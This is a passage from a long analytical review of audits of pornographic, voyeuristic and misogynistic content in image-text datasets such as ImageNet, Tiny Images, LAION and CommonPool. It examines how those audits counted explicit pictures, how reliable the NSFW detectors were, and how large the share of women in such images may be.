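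Prabhu and Birhane also say that ImageNet contains underage nudity, and they name 30 classes with pictures of infants or children, including "bassinet" and "screwdriver". The survey had no separate category for children, so the paper gives no count of such pictures.

### Why 61 is a minimum

The volunteers looked at five classes almost completely and at the other 995 hardly at all. Five classes of average size would account for about 6,650 of the 7,000 pictures, leaving perhaps 350 from elsewhere. Yet the list includes three pictures from the shower cap class, one from holster and one from kimono, all classes with low average scores. Prabhu and Birhane don't explain how these pictures reached the volunteers. All five are in the category of exposed private parts and make up half the pictures in it.

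Three pictures with the highest possible score would raise the average of a class of 1,330 by only about 0.002, so a search by class average could not have pointed to shower caps. Such a search finds classes where nearly every picture is somewhat suggestive, but it is bad at finding one explicit picture among a thousand ordinary ones. The detector had already scored every picture individually, so the volunteers could have checked the 7,000 pictures with the highest porn scores in the whole subset. They would probably have found more explicit pictures, though fewer of the beach photographs.

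Requiring all five volunteers to agree that a picture is voyeuristic also lowers the count. The audit covers only the contest subset, which leaves out nearly all of ImageNet's categories of people.

None of this casts doubt on the 61 pictures, which anyone with the dataset can look up and judge for themselves. But 61 out of 1.33 million, or about one in 22,000, is the lowest plausible value for the true rate, not an estimate of it.

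Prabhu and Birhane wanted a list of actual pictures that someone could remove, so they were right to search the worst classes, where those pictures were likely to be. This gives a minimum count for the subset but no upper limit, which a random sample could have provided. If the subset really had only 61 such pictures, 7,000 drawn at random would most likely include none. By a standard rule of thumb, finding none in 7,000 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 7,000, or fewer than about 570 pictures in the subset.

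### Women in the census

The census in *Large image datasets* uses a face-analysis toolkit called InsightFace, which found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. It labelled 73,746 of them as men and 26,840 as women, so about 27% of the people with a gender label were women. The women's average estimated age was under 26, compared with 33 for the men. But women were a large majority in the five classes that the detector rated most sexual, where average gender scores were 0.16 to 0.19, close to the female end of the scale.

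The 27% figure is unreliable because InsightFace found less than a fifth as many faces as a later count cited by Luccioni and Crawford. That count, made with Amazon's detector and then checked by human annotators, found 562,626 faces in a slightly larger version of the subset. If InsightFace was better at finding the faces of one gender, the share of women would be wrong. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* cites a 2019 analysis that put the share of women at roughly 40%.

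Prabhu and Birhane compared InsightFace with a second model, DEX. The two models' counts of people per class correlated almost perfectly (0.97), but their estimates of gender imbalance within a class correlated less well (0.72), and their estimates of average age less still (0.57). Prabhu and Birhane conclude that models that do well on images like their training data can do poorly on others. They also reject inferring gender from a person's appearance as "scientifically flawed" and warn that it could be abused, and they acknowledge the moral paradox of using such models in their own audit.

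Anyone would expect pictures of bikinis and bras to show mostly women, so the finding about the five classes doesn't depend much on those models, but it is also a weaker finding. The detector that picked the classes is the same five-category network that wrongly flagged pictures of women three to six times as often as pictures of men in Leu and colleagues' test. The volunteers could correct the detector's mistakes on the pictures they saw, but not its choice of classes.

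ImageNet also has a class for swimming trunks, but it was not among the five the volunteers checked, so they did not look there for secretly taken pictures of men. The published list does not give the gender of the people shown. Voyeurs probably photographed women far more often than men, but the audit was not designed to measure the difference.

Prabhu and Birhane also tested whether a stranger could identify the people in these pictures. They used reverse image search engines, which match a face to other online photographs of the same person for a small fee. They found it easy to identify people pictured in classes such as bikini, maillot and brassiere. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors.

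Prabhu and Birhane did not publish how many people they had identified or in which pictures, because of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. They alerted the curators instead and emailed one of them a specific example. Withholding the details was surely right, though outsiders can't check the claim. It is also slightly inconsistent with publishing the list of file names, which anyone with the dataset can use to find the voyeuristic pictures. They released the list to help other researchers study the problem, and to let those in countries with strict laws deal with the pictures as they need to.

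### Slurs and pictures in Tiny Images

The evidence on Tiny Images is mainly a count of pictures labelled with offensive nouns. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), charts these counts and shows the first 25 pictures for each of four nouns: a racist slur and three abusive words for women. VentureBeat reported nearly 2,000 pictures under the racist slur, and Gizmodo reported more than 1,750. VentureBeat also names "rape suspect" and "child molester" as labels. In total, thousands of pictures had racist or misogynistic labels, according to SFI's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), a statement from the Irish centre where Birhane worked.

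These labels can do harm whatever the pictures show, because a model trained on them learns to attach a sexual insult to photographs of women who may just have been standing at a party. But a picture with such a label is not necessarily explicit. The search engines returned pictures they associated with the word, which could include pornography, film stills and ordinary snapshots.

Prabhu and Birhane report no detector scores or hand survey for Tiny Images. But VentureBeat wrote that the dataset contained photographs taken up women's skirts, and in 2021 it described the audit as an "NSFW analysis" of Tiny Images. Both descriptions fit the ImageNet part of the paper. Tiny Images very probably contained pornography, because its program saved whatever the search engines returned for words like these, but Prabhu and Birhane give no figure.

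The three creators of Tiny Images withdrew it at the end of June 2020, days after the audit came out. In their letter, as quoted by Fox News, they conceded that the dataset had derogatory terms as categories and contained "offensive images", but did not say how many were sexual. They blamed their automated method of collecting the pictures. They also wrote that such material "alienates an important part of our community" and adds to harmful biases in systems trained on it. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

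The auditors had suggested the milder step of deleting the offensive nouns and their pictures, as ImageNet's team was already doing with its categories of people. That would have dealt with what the audit had documented, but it would have left any offensive pictures filed under harmless nouns. The creators had no confidence that people could find those pictures because the images were so small. Gizmodo reported that the dataset would not return.

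Withdrawing Tiny Images was the more thorough remedy, but nobody can now get an official copy to measure how much pornography it held. More than 1,700 papers had cited the dataset, and two much smaller and very popular datasets drawn from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stayed in use.

### What ImageNet changed

ImageNet's team had begun making corrections before the audit. They started this work in September 2018, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), and closed downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, leaving only the contest subset available. They announced their first results in September 2019, while an online art project called ImageNet Roulette was drawing attention to the labels ImageNet gave people.

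The team judged the word naming each of the 2,832 categories of people. It found 438 words offensive in any context and another 1,155 that could be offensive in some contexts, The Art Newspaper (2019) reported. Removing these 1,593 categories meant removing 600,040 pictures. The team then asked paid workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining word brought a picture to mind, and removed words such as "philanthropist", which describe something a photograph can't show. Luccioni and Crawford count 158 remaining categories of people in the version released in 2021, and just over a million fewer pictures in the dataset overall.

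Both tests applied to the words used as labels, and Yang and colleagues warn that "safe" meant only that the label itself did not seem offensive. The word "model" passes easily, since it is neither offensive nor hard to picture. Luccioni and Crawford found that this category in the pruned version consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. They give no count, but their rough description is enough to show that pruning the labels had missed these pictures.

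They also found 25,593 pictures from deleted categories that were still in the dataset because they were also labeled with a category that hadn't been deleted. Some pictures from "cover girl" remained under "G-string", and some from "lover" remained under "bosom".

The pruning could not have removed any of the pictures that Prabhu and Birhane listed. They are all in the contest subset, and the review covered only categories of people, not objects such as bikinis and miniskirts. ImageNet (2021) confirmed in a March notice that the change did not affect the 1,000 contest categories.

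The same notice announced a version of the contest subset with blurred faces. Models trained on the blurred pictures lost less than one percentage point of accuracy overall, according to AI Business' *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset; object recognition algorithms maintain accuracy*, though they lost more on objects that people hold near their faces, such as masks and harmonicas. Yang and Yau (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found that what these models learned was just as useful for other tasks.

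Blurring makes the women whom Prabhu and Birhane had identified much harder to trace by face search, but it changes nothing else about the pictures. A woman photographed secretly on a beach is still in the dataset, and a photograph taken up someone's skirt may not show a face at all. Blurring also protects people only when researchers use the blurred version. The team told VentureBeat in 2021 that it planned to replace the original subset, but Luccioni and Crawford found both versions on ImageNet's website in their 2024 study.

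Prabhu and Birhane had asked for more than this. They wanted the curators to remove the pictures in all four categories from the subset and, where a class needed replacements, to use pictures of people who had agreed to take part and been paid. They acknowledged that only wealthy institutions might be able to afford such datasets, and that the people in them might mostly be those who needed the money.

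There is no sign that the curators removed the listed pictures. In October 2019, before the audit, the team wrote that it was dealing with "potentially questionable photos" and updating the contest data, and hoped to release the first changes by the end of the year. The 2021 notice covers the categories of people and the blurred faces, but does not mention deleting photographs from the contest subset. Luccioni and Crawford write that the subset had not been updated since 2014. If so, the listed pictures of women were still in the subset more than three years after the list came out.

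There is no obvious technical reason for this. Deleting 61 pictures from a set of 1.33 million would hardly affect anyone's results, and the team was willing to offer a version with faces blurred in about 243,000 pictures, even though researchers like a benchmark to stay fixed so that they can compare new results with old ones.

Prabhu and Birhane also objected that the paper on blurring did not cite their audit, although they had recommended blurring faces and had tried several times to contact the team. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, they accused the team of a "tactical abdication of responsibility". Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the paper, said that an updated version would cite them.

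## Searches and automated counts in LAION-400M and its successors

Soon after LAION-400M came out in 2021, Birhane and Prabhu audited it with Emmanuel Kahembwe of the University of Edinburgh. The dataset was about 300 times the size of ImageNet's contest subset and had no classes, so a hand survey like Birhane and Prabhu's earlier one was impractical. Instead, the three entered words into the dataset's search page and then counted words in its captions. The searches returned a great deal of pornography, and the counts found a great many sexual captions, but neither method measures what share of the dataset is explicit. The best evidence on that share comes from a small hand check by LAION.

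### Ordinary words on the search page

LAION's search page let anyone type in a word and see matching pictures. It used CLIP to turn the word into a list of numbers and showed the pictures whose lists were closest, rather than searching the captions. Users soon complained that harmless words brought up pornography, and Birhane and colleagues tested the version of the page available on 12 September 2021.

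The auditors got pornographic pictures when they searched for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman", for the family words "aunty", "mummy", "maa" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), and even for "big" and "small". The pictures clearly came from pornographic websites. Some showed rape scenes, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities, who almost certainly had not agreed to them. The way people write alt text partly explains these results. The auditors found that words such as "mom", "sister" and "nun" were common in the alt text of explicit pictures, which they attribute mainly to website owners trying to attract search engines.

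The researchers published blurred screenshots but no counts, so the share of explicit results for each word is unknown. They report nausea and headaches from the work, which they did away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the pictures.

The search page always showed the closest matches, however rare they were in the dataset. If only 0.3% of 414 million pictures were explicit, that would still be 1.2 million, more than enough to fill a page of results for "aunty". The order of the results also depended on CLIP, which may have learned from its own training data to link "Latina" with pornography. In that case, the page would show pornography first even if most pictures captioned "Latina" were ordinary portraits. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original page is no longer online, so nobody can repeat the searches there,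 although its code is still available.

### Counting words in captions

To find out whether the search tool was to blame, the auditors searched LAION's table of captions and links for captions containing "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "Latina" or "nun". They counted how many of these entries had at least one of seven terms in the caption or the link: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common swear word. They also recorded which tag LAION had given each entry.

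| Word | Captions with the word | With a listed term in caption or link | Of these, tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 (1.4%) | 2,291 (19.4%) | 9,327 (79.2%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 (8.6%) | 5,724 (53.7%) | 4,013 (37.7%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 (9.9%) | 863 (31.3%) | 1,623 (58.8%) |

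These counts don't depend on how CLIP ranks pictures, so if they are even roughly right, the search tool can't be the only reason these words led to pornography. But they are counts of words rather than of explicit pictures, and the seven terms are a crude test.

"Hot" is the most doubtful of the seven terms because the same letters occur in "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", and many web addresses include a folder called "photos". Likewise, "sex" occurs in "Essex" and "unisex", and "rape" in "grape". Birhane and colleagues call their method a "simple string-match search", which would normally count parts of words. They can't have searched for "desi" that way, though, because they would have matched "design" and "designer", which surely appear in far more than 34,516 of 414 million captions. They may have required whole words for the seven terms as well, but they don't say so. Even whole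 words would produce some false matches, such as a nun costume in adult sizes or a recipe for a hot desi curry.

The search had no control, such as captions containing "dog" or "Norwegian", to show how often the seven terms turn up by accident. The rate for "nun", the lowest of the three at 16.4%, is a rough substitute. If accidental matches are equally common for all three words, they account for at most 16.4% of each word's pairs. At least 17.7% of the "desi" pairs and 11.8% of the "Latina" pairs would then contain a listed term for some other reason, most likely a sexual one. The assumption is weaker for "Latina", since stock agencies probably use that word in many captions that also contain "photo".

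The list also leaves out "nude" and "naked", has few terms that would match captions in other languages, and, as printed, includes "xxxx" but not the more common "xxx". The auditors found many harmless pictures with obscene captions, including innocent photographs of schoolgirls captioned with terms that paedophiles search for, so a sexual caption doesn't always indicate a sexual picture. They concede that proper filtering would need much more sophisticated techniques than theirs.

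CLIP filtering may have made the captions worse. The auditors tested two captions for a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut had a CLIP similarity of 0.28, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit had 0.31. LAION's cut-off was 0.3, so it would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. The test shows that this can happen, but because the auditors wrote both captions themselves, it doesn't show that it happened often.

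### LAION's claim of under 1%

Schuhmann wrote that the NSFW rate was below 1%, low enough "to make this not an issue". His figure describes the whole dataset, so it can be consistent with the 34.1% for "desi", which describes only pairs with that word in the caption. The three words account for about 89,000 pairs, or 0.02% of the dataset. Even if all 25,201 pairs with a listed term were explicit, they would make up 0.006% of it. The auditors also chose words they already associated with pornographic results, so the rates for those words cannot be used to estimate the rate in the other 99.98% of the captions.

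The 3,456 pairs that LAION checked by hand are more useful for estimating the overall rate. Twelve (0.35%) were NSFW. If the pairs were a random sample, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%, or roughly 0.7 to 2.5 million pictures in the whole dataset. Schuhmann does not explain how LAION picked the pairs or what the checkers counted as NSFW. With those reservations, his figure of under 1% looks right.

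However, his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A model learns what "Latina" means from the pictures with that word in their captions, so the rate among those pictures matters more for the women the word describes than the rate among all 414 million pictures. The overall rate can be low even if the rate for a few words is very high, and the caption counts suggest that this is the case here, even after a generous allowance for "photo".

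LAION's tags also performed poorly in the hand check. Of the 12 NSFW pairs, LAION's software had flagged 4 and missed 8. It had also flagged 73 harmless pairs, so only about one flag in 19 was right. The software missed two thirds of the NSFW pairs even though Schuhmann describes the tagging as cautious, accepting more false alarms in order to miss less. Eight misses in 3,456 pairs would correspond to somewhere between 0.4 and 1.9 million unflagged explicit pictures in the dataset. Users who followed LAION's advice and removed the tagged pictures would have kept these. LAION also searched for signs of children only among pictures tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE", so that search did not cover explicit pictures with neither tag.

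The software tagged a picture "NSFW" only if the two category words closest to it in CLIP were both sexual. If one was sexual and the other was, for example, "selfie", the tag was "UNSURE". Schuhmann and colleagues' paper on LAION-400M reports that under 1% of the pictures were "detected as NSFW", but the software had flagged 77 of the 3,456 hand-checked pairs, or 2.2%. The second figure is probably higher because it includes the "UNSURE" tags.

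The auditors cited results from their own table, such as the 164 "NSFW" tags among 11,782 "desi" pairs, as evidence that the tags were unreliable. This is weaker evidence than LAION's hand check. Another 2,291 of those pairs were tagged "UNSURE", and some of the 9,327 tagged "UNLIKELY" may have been harmless pictures with "photo" in the link, and so correctly tagged. Checking a sample of a hundred would have shown roughly how many were.

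Birhane and colleagues wanted a licence that limited the dataset's use outside research. They did not ask LAION to withdraw it, arguing that researchers keep using withdrawn datasets anyway and that closing this one would make it harder to study.

### The 3% figure for LAION-5B

LAION-5B, released in March 2022, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) write in *LAION-5B* that findings like those of the 2021 audit led them to improve the tagging. They still left pornography in, so that researchers could study it and users could decide for themselves. Each picture now has a score from 0 to 1 instead of one of three tags. The score comes from the small CLIP-based detector that Leu and colleagues later tested on pictures of women and men.

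*LAION-5B*, LAION's announcement of the dataset (Beaumont, 2022), reports that LAION flagged 3% of the pictures as NSFW: 2.9% of the pairs with English captions, 3.3% of those in other languages, and 3% of those with no clear language. In total, about 180 million pictures scored above 0.5. Beaumont warns that these percentages may be overestimates.

In the *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, LAION uses "NSFW" to mean "pornographic or sexualized content", so the 3% of pictures it counted as NSFW includes some that are only suggestive. According to the same appendix, an earlier detector that LAION tried and replaced also counted "sexy" pictures as NSFW, along with pornography and hentai. In a test, that detector caught 96% of the NSFW pictures but also flagged 8% of the harmless ones.

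The newer detector correctly classified 96.1% of 3,000 test pictures, half of them unsafe. It flagged about 3% of LAION-5B, so its false-positive rate on ordinary web pictures must be below the 3.9% error rate from the test, but LAION does not report it. If the true share of explicit pictures were 0.35%, as in the LAION-400M hand check, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

The difference between "under 1%" for LAION-400M and "3%" for LAION-5B is not evidence that LAION-5B has more pornography, because LAION used a different detector for each dataset. For LAION-5B, it also accepted weaker matches between picture and caption, with a cut-off of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for the rest, which could have raised or lowered the share of explicit pictures. Checking a few thousand random pictures from each dataset by hand would give a much better comparison.

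### Counts of "inappropriate" pictures

Some automated audits look for a much broader category than sexual content. One tool, Q16, is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, about whether anything in the data might be offensive, insulting, threatening or upsetting. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes how Q16 was built by adapting CLIP with pictures that 2,716 people had rated as morally good or bad. It also reports the results of running Q16 on ImageNet's contest subset and on OpenImages, a collection of everyday scenes.

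Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 ImageNet pictures (3.0%) and 43,395 of 1,743,042 OpenImages pictures (2.5%). These figures don't measure pornography, since the ImageNet classes with the most flags were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Q16 also flagged hundreds of pictures of ticks and spiders. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which uses Q16 to test image generators, notes that Q16 tends to flag some unobjectionable pictures.

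Researchers who looked through the pictures flagged by Q16 found exposed genitals in the ImageNet classes "bookshop", "bikini" and "swimming trunks". Of these three classes, Prabhu and Birhane's volunteers had looked closely only at "bikini", which confirms that their total of about 60 pictures was a minimum. The researchers also found misogynistic pictures that the volunteers had not listed, including one of an injured woman in an abaya. In OpenImages, flagged pictures of posters often showed pornography. The researchers did not count the sexual pictures in either dataset, and they recommend running a pornography detector alongside Q16.

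LAION also ran Q16 on the English part of LAION-5B. The appendix presents the results as a cloud of the most common caption words. Pornography is one of the main themes, along with weapons, murder, racism and slavery. A word cloud can show which themes are common among the flagged pictures, but not how many pictures belong to each.

### The 12% rise in hateful text

*Into the LAION's Den* (2023), by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and found a rise of about 12% in hateful text. The figure comes from the captions alone and does not measure a rise in pornography.

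Researchers sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. Pysentimiento, a language tool trained to recognise misogyny and racism, scored each caption for hatefulness, targeting of a person and aggression. The share of captions with any score above 0.5 was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

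Those figures give an increase of 15%. The published figure of 12% is deliberately cautious because it compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in more than size. For the larger one, LAION lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 and may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The researchers mention both possibilities. Isolating the effect of size would require building a small and a large dataset from the same pages with the same cut-off.

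About 6.3% of the pictures that LAION's detector scored at 0.5 or above for explicit content had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. The language tool may score some captions as hateful partly because their wording is pornographic. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.967 to "slave punished by angry blond mistress", which reads like the title of an adult film. If so, some of the 12% rise could reflect more pornographic captions rather than more hateful ones, but the study can't separate the two.

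Filtering by picture alone would leave most of the hateful captions in place, because far more pictures are unflagged than flagged. Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures whose captions described sexual violence against women. They recommend checking both the picture and the text, and publishing the raw scores so that users can choose their own thresholds.

### CommonPool and newer datasets

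DataComp's CommonPool, released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion image-text pairs, more than twice as many as LAION-5B. According to *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), CommonPool's makers removed NSFW pictures with a modified version of LAION-5B's detector. They checked it against Google's SafeSearch, though agreement between two detectors is only weak evidence that either is right.

CommonPool's makers started with 16.8 billion downloaded pictures and removed 4 billion. Those 4 billion include duplicates and pictures that also appear in the test sets researchers use to grade models, so the figure is not a count of pornography.

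Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool for personal information. They estimate that it has at least 136,000 pictures of people's résumés, and that its face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million pictures of real faces, even though the face detector had found about 90% of faces in a test by CommonPool's makers. The NSFW filter could also have missed many explicit pictures despite a high detection rate. If 0.35% of the 16.8 billion pictures were explicit and the filter caught 95% of them, it would still have let through about 3 million.

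*mOSCAR* (2024) presents a collection of web pages in many languages, with their pictures. Its makers flagged a picture if its porn and hentai scores on a five-class detector added up to more than 0.8 and NudeNet also found an exposed body part. They deleted every page with a flagged picture, which removed 0.5% of all pictures. They then looked at 1,000 deleted pictures and 1,000 kept ones, and found that 63.4% of the deleted pictures and none of the kept ones were NSFW. Many of the other deleted pictures were presumably harmless ones from the same pages.

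These two samples allow an estimate of the NSFW share of the original collection. The NSFW pictures among those deleted make up about 0.3% of that collection. Finding none in 1,000 kept pictures means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of the kept pictures were NSFW. The original share was therefore probably between 0.3% and 0.6%, close to the range from LAION's hand check. The definition of "NSFW" may differ between the two datasets, so the agreement could be partly luck. But both estimates are well below the 3% that LAION's detector flagged in LAION-5B.

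*MONET* (2026) describes a newer dataset for training text-to-image models, with 118.6 million pictures left after safety filtering. Its makers first dropped 1.29 million pictures that were not in the cleaned-up edition of LAION's English data, which LAION made after a researcher found child abuse material in LAION-5B. They then ran three detectors on the rest and removed every picture that at least one flagged, another 1.19 million, or about 1%. Using several detectors makes sense because one of them, Bumble's, missed more than a quarter of the pornography in Riccio and colleagues' test. But removing every picture that any detector flags also combines their false positives, so the share of explicit pictures was probably below 1%.

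To check the result, MONET's makers took a small set of NSFW pictures, found the 100 pictures in the dataset that looked most like them, and saw nothing harmful. This search is more likely to find a leftover explicit picture than a check of 100 random ones, but it can miss explicit pictures that look different from the examples, and it gives no upper limit on how many remain. The *mOSCAR* check, which used only 2,000 pictures, does give an upper limit.

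### Closed datasets

Companies that keep their training data private have had no comparable audits. Schuhmann and colleagues list OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP, and Google's 1.8 billion for its ALIGN model and 6.6 billion for BASIC. Outsiders can't search these captions, run a detector on the pictures or draw a random sample, so they don't know what share is explicit, how many of those pictures show women, or whether anyone removed a picture when the person in it complained.

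Trained models give limited evidence of what their training data contained. In the 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues examined a single unit, number 1,543, in one version of CLIP. An artificial picture generated to activate this unit as strongly as possible had phallic shapes, and the texts that activated it most were sexual phrases. CLIP must have learned this from its training pairs, so OpenAI's collection very probably included some sexual material, though this doesn't show how much.

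The auditors thought it almost certain that large companies' filtered datasets had the same problems as LAION-400M. Some of the same material probably does remain in them, because no filter catches everything, but the amounts could be very different. A company that spent heavily on filtering might have a hundredth of LAION's rate, while one that made little effort might have a higher rate than LAION. LAION has attracted most of the criticism partly because it published enough for critics to examine.

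Without releasing any of the data, a company could report what its filter removed and what people found in random samples of the removed and kept pictures, as *mOSCAR* did. Outsiders would have to trust the company's results, and Birhane and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a company's audit of itself is less credible than an independent one.

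## How far the explicit images are images of women

Díaz, Dev and colleagues write in *SoUnD Framework* (2023) that audits of ImageNet, Tiny Images and LAION-400M found explicit imagery "predominantly depicting women". That is probably true, but the two audits they cite, both by Birhane and Prabhu, don't give a count of the women and men in the explicit pictures, so "predominantly" could mean 60% or 95%.

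The share of explicit pictures that show women is different from the share of pictures of women that are explicit. The first can be very high even when the second is tiny.

### Two shares and how they relate

In a made-up example, a dataset has a million pictures, each showing one person, with 270,000 of women and 730,000 of men. A thousand of the pictures are explicit, and 800 of those show women. Women are then 27% of the people in the dataset but 80% of the people in its explicit pictures.

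Of the 270,000 pictures of women, 800 (0.30%) are explicit, compared with 200 (0.027%) of the 730,000 pictures of men. A picture of a woman is therefore about 11 times as likely to be explicit as a picture of a man.

Write $s$ for women's share of the explicit pictures and $w$ for their share of all pictures of people. The ratio between the two rates is

$$R = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{1-w}{w}$$

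which here gives $4 \times 2.70 = 10.8$. The number of explicit pictures cancels out, so an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing the prevalence.

The ratio is sensitive to both shares. The 27% matches the face-analysis estimate for ImageNet's contest subset, but Girrbach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Dulhanty and Wong that women were 41.6% of the faces there. With 41.6%, the ratio is 5.6 if women are 80% of the explicit pictures and 27 if they are 95%.

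Pictures of a woman with a man count toward both the share of pictures that show women and the share that show men. If 60 of 100 explicit pictures show a woman alone, 30 show a woman with a man, and 10 show a man alone, then women appear in 90% of the pictures, men appear in 40%, and 69% of the people are women. An audit that reports only the 90% figure will make men seem rarer than they are. In Riccio and colleagues' test, 75 of the 81 artworks that all three detectors flagged showed a woman and 11 showed a man, so at least five showed both.

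### What the audits measured

| Evidence | What it measures | Which share it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class scores | Average sexual score and average gender score of each class | Neither, because it compares whole classes |
| List of 60 ImageNet pictures | Type of picture, without the gender of the people | The first, if someone recorded their gender |
| "Latina" and "desi" caption counts | Captions or links with a sexual term | The second, but for words and with no comparison for men |
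| Detector tests on harmless pictures | False positives for women and men | Neither, but it shows how far a detector could distort both |
| Girrbach and colleagues' labels | Perceived gender of people in LAION-400M | The baseline, $w$ |
| Díaz and colleagues' test | Sexual content in pictures whose captions have certain identity terms | The second, but for words |

There seems to be no published figure for either share in any of these datasets. Díaz and colleagues recommend measuring the second, as the proportion of sexual images broken down by perceived identity. They rate the effort as "low" but don't report a result.

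Someone with a copy of ImageNet could record the gender of the people in the 60 listed pictures in an afternoon, but the result would mostly reflect where the auditors looked, because 55 of the pictures come from five classes of women's clothing.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

The best baseline is the set of gender labels that Girrbach and colleagues published in October 2025 for about 200 million people in LAION-400M. A program called YOLO11 first drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million boxes in all. One person checked 200 of the pictures and found that the boxes were right in 82.5%, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

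The team dropped any box with a side under 30 pixels, because gender labels from software and from people did not match reliably below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107,545,236 pictures.

Three vision-language models then labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label, and all three models had agreed on nearly all of them. The team trained a smaller classifier on 80,000 of these boxes and used it to label the whole dataset.

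The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes set aside for testing. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the test boxes were also ones that the models had agreed on, and the original three models agreed on only 73% of the 3 million boxes. On two other collections, which people had labelled, the classifier scored 95% and 90%. The team attributes the lower score partly to mistakes in that collection's labels.

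Two people also labelled 648 of the LAION pictures. They found no case where the classifier had confused a woman with a man, but the classifier sometimes chose a gender when they thought the picture was unclear. In some of these pictures the person was mostly hidden, and the classifier had apparently relied on the clothes.

In the full dataset, about 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Women are therefore about 45% of the people with a clear label. If women were 80% of the people in explicit pictures, a picture of a woman would be about five times as likely to be explicit as a picture of a man. About 17% of the pictures of people show both women and men. The team found a similar balance in CC12M, a web-scraped dataset of 12 million pictures.

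None of the accuracy tests covered explicit images separately, and there are reasons to expect more errors on them. There may be no clothes to go by, a close-up may leave out the face, and a box around one person in a couple will often include parts of the other.

Girrbach and colleagues don't give a gender split for explicit pictures in their main text or appendices. But their labels carry LAION's picture numbers, so a researcher could estimate the split by matching the labels with LAION's "NSFW" tags and then checking the tagged pictures by hand. In LAION's hand check, about one tagged picture in 19 was really NSFW, so finding 400 would take about 7,700 checks. If 80% of those 400 showed women, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The result would describe only the explicit pictures that the tagging software caught, which made up a third of the explicit pictures in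 LAION's check.

### Do models learn the imbalance?

Girrbach and colleagues made the labels mainly to test whether models pick up gender imbalances from their training data. For each word that can describe a person, such as "sailor", they took the pictures with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how closely CLIP models trained on LAION-400M linked the same word with women:

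$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F(c) - \bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the word, $F$ and $M$ are sets of pictures of women and men, $\bar{s}_F(c)$ and $\bar{s}_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities to the pictures in each set, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of the similarities across both sets. The score is positive if the word is closer to the pictures of women. For Stable Diffusion, the team generated 100 pictures for each word and calculated the share that showed women.

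A straight line fitted to the results for one CLIP model explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in the model's scores, depending on which photographs made up $F$ and $M$. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% and 64%. The team's summary is that the data predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in both kinds of model.

The training data predicted 60 to 70% of the bias, but this doesn't mean that they caused that share. Researchers could establish that only by changing the data and training new models. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on parts of LAION-5B, so that comparison assumes that LAION-5B and LAION-400M have similar imbalances.

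The figure also doesn't measure sexual bias, because most of the words were occupations and social roles. Some came from a list in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that includes "hypersexual" and "exotic", but the line fitted that list less well, and there is no separate result for sexual words. If models learn from captions that nurses are women, they can presumably learn to connect women with pornographic words in the same way, but the figure doesn't show how strongly they do so.

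### Sexual topics in the appendices

In another analysis, Girrbach and colleagues looked for the topics most associated with each of 14 groups, such as Latino women and white men. Pornography isn't among the top 20 topics for any group. The closest topics include contraception and beauty pageants for white women and "male impotence" for white men.

This is very weak evidence of how much pornography the dataset contains. The topics came from new captions written by a vision-language model, which the team had prompted to use "plain, objective and scientific language". The team also notes that the model's makers had tuned it for safety, which reduces inappropriate content. Such a model might well describe a pornographic photograph as a woman lying on a bed.

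A second appendix, which uses the original captions, has more informative results. The team scored them with Pysentimiento, the hate-speech tool used in the 2023 study *Into the LAION's Den*. Captions of pictures of women scored higher for hatefulness, targeting and aggression than captions of pictures of men. A large share of the captions with high hatefulness scores were NSFW.

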